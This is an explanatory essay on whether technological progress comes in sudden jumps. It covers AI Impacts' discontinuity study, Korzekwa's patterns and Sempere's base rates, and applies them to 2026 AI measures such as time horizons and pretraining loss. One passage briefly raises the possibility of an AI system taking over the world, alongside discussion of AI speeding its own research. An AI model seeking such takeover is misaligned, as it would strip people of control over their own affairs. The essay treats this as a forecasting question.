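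This fits Grace's earlier suggestion that progress is smoother in whatever people are really trying to improve. But features such as height and length are also easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find. The choice of curve also affects the average for product features. The tonnage and displacement of British battleships together account for 19 discontinuities, all of which disappear if the trends are treated as hyperbolas. Without them, the average would be about 3.4, still far above the rest.

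Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those fifteen at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If the link is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress is likely to follow.

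Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. The method probably creates some of the link, because it compares the first advances of a fast period with the slow average rate before them.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, returned to the same material to ask how important new technologies usually arrive. He left out advances that mainly required someone with the means and the desire to build something big, which excludes many of the ships and buildings. He described four patterns:

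- The first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use.
- Progress is often faster after a major advance than before it.
- Lesser-known but notable advances usually come shortly before the famous one.
- Experts disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it.

Several of the ten events fit the first pattern. The first transatlantic cable failed after three weeks, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Korzekwa suggests that people trying to reach a milestone improve the one quality they need and sacrifice others. Builders trying to get a bomber across an ocean, for example, might give up its ability to carry bombs. A nearly useless machine can therefore produce a jump of centuries in one metric. Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception he knew of. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly,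 in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

For the second pattern, Korzekwa compared how long performance took to double. The speed of crossing the Atlantic doubled in roughly 300 years under sail, in about 50 years with steam, and twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. The maximum intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. These comparisons support Grace's observation without relying on the formula for discontinuities. But computer hardware is an obvious counterexample, since it improved very smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

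The third pattern helps explain why so many famous inventions made no clear jump. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that progress just before a celebrated advance had been fast enough to shrink or remove the jump. The laser, for example, followed other very bright light sources, including the argon flash, an explosively driven light from the early 1940s. Korzekwa thought the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and about 1950 might explain the whole pattern, because when progress accelerates steeply, every advance follows a period of unprecedented progress.

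The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel through very long wires, and the dispute eventually led to the cable's failure. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb not to work at all. Korzekwa distinguished this uncertainty from ignorance because the people involved mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and knew which parts they did not understand.

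Korzekwa had not tested the patterns statistically, and most of his examples had begun as candidate discontinuities. He thought there was a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns was mostly wrong. If AI followed these patterns, he expected important new capabilities to appear first in poor systems and then improve very quickly. He allowed for an exception like the atomic bomb, where a government spends billions and the first version is already dangerous.

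## What the findings can say about technology in general and about AI

AI Impacts found large robust discontinuities in 32 per cent of its trends, but this share cannot be applied to technology in general, because the researchers were looking for technologies and metrics that had jumped. AI Impacts warned that its cases were probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. It wanted to learn roughly how easy such jumps are to find and when they tend to happen. To measure how common they are, it would have needed a well-defined set of metrics and good data on each, which are rare.

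The 32 per cent is therefore at best a rough upper bound. The true share could be higher, because the search also missed jumps. The researchers found no usable data for many suggestions, and Grace's robustness test removed jumps in trends too patchy to judge. But the choice of cases probably raises the figure by more than these gaps lower it.

### Sempere's sample of fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere met the same difficulty in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, his study of ship sizes and journeys around the world. Someone had told him about the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so he couldn't use it to estimate how often surprising ships appear. He found four jumps in journeys around the world, but their sizes depended on whether he used the travel time or its logarithm. The change from expeditions to liners and trains, which he dated to 1870, was 740 years ahead of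 trend using travel time and 1,986 years ahead using the logarithm. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the figures were one year and 27.5 years. Sempere suggested that anyone who wanted a base rate should work through a ready-made list instead.

In 2020 he did this himself with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its progress had jumped. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the sample. These were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

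This approach is much looser than AI Impacts' method, and Sempere acknowledged that a person interested in jumps may see too many of them. But it let him include technologies that have no convenient series of measurements. He guessed that a thorough investigation would find that a third of his 12 big jumps were large and robust, or 4 technologies in 50 (roughly 10 per cent). He also thought AI Impacts' standard of robustness was too strict, because it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

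Sempere then estimated how soon a jump comes. Leaving out printing, he found that technologies with big jumps took 88 years on average to reach one, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so each year, and that one about which nothing else is known has about a 0.1 per cent chance. AI Impacts also arrived at 0.1 per cent, but the agreement is weak evidence because the group averaged over metrics it had selected for their jumps.

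For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large robust discontinuity to 30 per cent, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2 per cent if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He did so partly because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. He based the figures on his experience as a forecaster rather than a calculation, and expected them to change if he thought about them more. He added that such estimates might hold only while humans do the research.

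A member of the AI Impacts project replied with an account of how the two sets of figures fit together. The project had narrowed its cases in stages. It began with technologies that someone had suggested, kept those that looked promising after a little research, then those with a measured jump of more than ten years, and finally those with a large robust one. The 32 per cent is the share of promising cases that reached the last stage. Sempere had estimated something else, the share of all technologies that would look promising in the first place. Multiplying the two gives about the same answer as his guess of 4 in 50:

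0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

AI Impacts had also studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. He had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found a large robust discontinuity in three of those seven (43 per cent). Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to prove the 32 per cent figure wrong. If it were right, there would be a 28 per cent chance of exactly two jumps among the eight and a 27 per cent chance of exactly three.

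The same person noted that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, are very broad, while others, such as condoms, are narrow. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is more likely to have a jump somewhere, and the rate for any single technology must be lower. Sempere checked his data and found that big jumps were equally common in both kinds of category, at 24 per cent, but medium jumps were more common in broad categories, at 29 per cent compared with 10 per cent in narrow ones.

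AI is certainly a broad field, and people who worry about a leap worry about any ability that could give someone great power. Suppose there are ten such abilities, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a jump. The chance that at least one of them jumps is then:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The true figure would be lower if the abilities tend to improve together. Even so, when jumps are rare in each metric, there can still be a substantial chance of a jump in at least one. Whether that jump matters depends on the ability. The AI Impacts member pointed out that a leap in diagnosing cancer seems harmless, while a leap in predicting geopolitics might not be.

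### Smooth curves and surprised people

One reader of Sempere's results thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging the risks of AI, because a researcher who digs through enough archives can find a metric on which nearly anything was continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic still took people by surprise. The reader proposed asking instead whether a change was sudden for other large groups and for the way they make decisions. The arrival of European ships would count as sudden for the Aztecs, even if the ships had grown steadily.

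Sempere replied that he had not explained his jumps away like this. Radar improved over several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a discontinuity, partly because it made German submarines much less effective. If he had wrongly explained away some other cases, the true share of big jumps would be higher than 24 per cent.

This answer supports his count, but the objection still applies to how people use such counts. A government or company that didn't know the trend could be as surprised by progress that followed it as by a discontinuity. A low rate of discontinuities is therefore reassuring mainly to people who follow the right metric.

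A second dispute was over whether GPT-3 was a case of continuous progress. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months before, had 17 billion. One commenter thought GPT-3 was clearly continuous progress, because OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably with size, built a larger one, and found that the pattern held. Another replied that what mattered was how far GPT-3 had improved on the best earlier result at predicting text and how long its training had taken, and that the developers' expectations were irrelevant.

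The first commenter argued that if there was a jump, it was a jump in spending, which forecasters should treat separately because they can often see whether one is likely. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion after five years, ten thousand times the cost of the AI projects of the day, which was about $100 million. At the rate AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power, a ten-thousandfold increase was equivalent to slightly less than four years of progress, too little for even a moderate discontinuity.

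Others pointed out that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had come from sudden investment. AI Impacts counts a jump whatever its cause, which is right for describing the past, but the cause matters for a forecast. If most past jumps happened because someone suddenly spent far more than anyone had before, AI is less likely to jump in this way once companies are already spending enormous sums on it.

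### Arguments that AI is different

AI Impacts used its base rate in its page about discontinuity around AGI, which it published on 23 February 2018 and last updated on 26 May 2020. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, presented the page as a written collection of the arguments, because she was disappointed that years of debate had changed so few minds. She thought a small group or an AI system could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, but that this was less likely.

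The page starts from a very low default chance of a jump and then considers reasons why AI might be an exception. AI Impacts found these reasons unconvincing, "but not decisively so". In May 2020, six weeks after Grace announced the results of the search, the page still based the default on the same five or so examples as in 2018. The group never replaced it with the new figures. A higher default would weaken the group's replies to several of the arguments for an exception, because those replies appeal to the rarity of jumps in general.

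One of those arguments compares humans with other apes. Humans evolved from our common ancestors in a short time, yet are vastly more successful than other apes, so a small improvement in AI might also have huge effects. AI Impacts replied that evolution had not been selecting for the things humans are good at, such as developing theories in physics. It also suspected that language and the sharing of inventions, rather than individual intelligence, explain much of human success.

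One argument for a sudden jump in AI progress is that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts said it would find this compelling if there were strong evidence that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Its historical cases give little support to the second claim. The *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun were feats of large-scale engineering, and nuclear weapons needed a vast industrial effort as well as new physics. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 is closer to a single discovery, but it came only a year after a related ceramic.

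There is now better evidence for the first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. But if he is right, developers have had the simple idea for years and have gained from it by adding hardware, data and refinements. AI Impacts allowed for this possibility in 2018 and noted that people would traditionally expect it to produce continuous progress.

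The argument from recursive self-improvement has gained more support. AI Impacts said the argument could become strong if there were good reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting feedback loop, or if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, introduced a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists that works through simple models of how AI may speed up AI research (METR, 2026).

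METR also studied the loop inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of this, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

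The doubling has another possible explanation. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread of short posts, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress had also doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through problems step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 might be the same change arriving later. If so, each company has sped up once for an ordinary reason, and the data do not yet show a strengthening feedback loop.

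A simple example shows why even a very powerful loop might not count as a discontinuity. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles some ability, and that the first takes a year to develop, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. The total time is:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

In theory, the ability would grow without limit within two years. But the AI Impacts formula measures each advance from the previous record. At the original pace, each generation would arrive a year after the one before it, so the second counts as six months early and the third as nine months early. Because no generation counts as a full year early, the formula would never show even a moderate discontinuity if someone measured every generation. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress.

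### The yardstick applied to AI in 2026

AI Impacts wrote in 2018 that it would consider a jump around AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial discontinuity in a metric people had already been trying to improve. One candidate is the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an AI system has a given chance of completing, usually 50 per cent. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

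Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Rapid growth makes AI Impacts' yardstick very demanding. If a metric doubles every d years, a jump of J years multiplies it by:

2^(J / d)

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, ten years of progress is about 33 doublings. The table compares this with explosives before the atomic bomb.

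| Metric | Doubling time | Gain needed for a 10-year jump | Gain needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive power per weight | 605 years | 1.2 per cent | 12 per cent |
| AI time horizon | 3.6 months (assumed) | about ten-billion-fold | about 10¹⁰⁰-fold |

An explosive only 12 per cent better than the previous best would have counted as a large discontinuity. If the best AI system could do 27-hour tasks, then at the assumed pace a new one would have to do tasks of about 146 million working years, at 2,000 hours a year, to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A new model that raised the limit overnight from 27 hours to one working year would be less than two years ahead of trend. It could transform many industries, but AI Impacts' method would treat it as continuous progress.

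Even if the doubling time were twice as long, a ten-year jump would still require an improvement of about a hundred thousand times. The choice of scale is a more serious problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the apparently rapid progress in hours may therefore reflect a modest improvement in ability. The record is also incomplete, because METR skips some models and has warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

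*Pretraining loss* is a metric closer to the underlying technology. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at position i, the loss over N positions is:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

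This is a change in the rate of progress, which is different from a jump. If progress becomes k times as fast and a new record comes Δt years after the last one, the record is ahead of the old trend by:

D = (k − 1) × Δt

If k is 7.1 and a new model comes out every three months, each model is about a year and a half ahead of the earlier trend. A ten-year discontinuity would require more than a year and a half without a new record, and then all the accumulated progress at once. With regular releases, AI Impacts would usually start a new trend at the third point and treat the faster pace as the expected one.

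The total fall in loss leads to the same conclusion. At the old rate, ten years of progress would lower the loss by 0.22. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Even if OpenAI had made the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4 to that later model in one step, it would equal just under seven years of progress at the old rate.

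This depends on where the trend starts, as it did for bridges. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. A trend starting with GPT-4 would have a rate close to zero, so the next advance would look huge. For example, if the loss had fallen by only 0.01 in those three years, a sudden drop of 0.05 would equal 15 years of progress at that rate. The long flat stretch makes this trend a poor basis for declaring a robust discontinuity.

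People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had used only a small amount of text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggested that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining, with two years of accumulated research and plenty of unused computing power to draw on. This explanation recalls the earlier dispute over spending, and if it is right, the faster pace might not last.

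Loss also doesn't capture much of what people care about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's models improved greatly at such tasks while their loss barely changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures of capability it examined, at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares rates of discovery before and after AI began to contribute. Software vulnerabilities were being discovered much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but the rate of discovering optimisations had not changed dramatically.

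None of these measurements is the substantial discontinuity that AI Impacts said would change its mind. But they support the objection that a smooth curve can still surprise people. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A forecaster who knew in advance that the loss would reach 0.76 still could not have known that groundbreaking mathematics would come with it.
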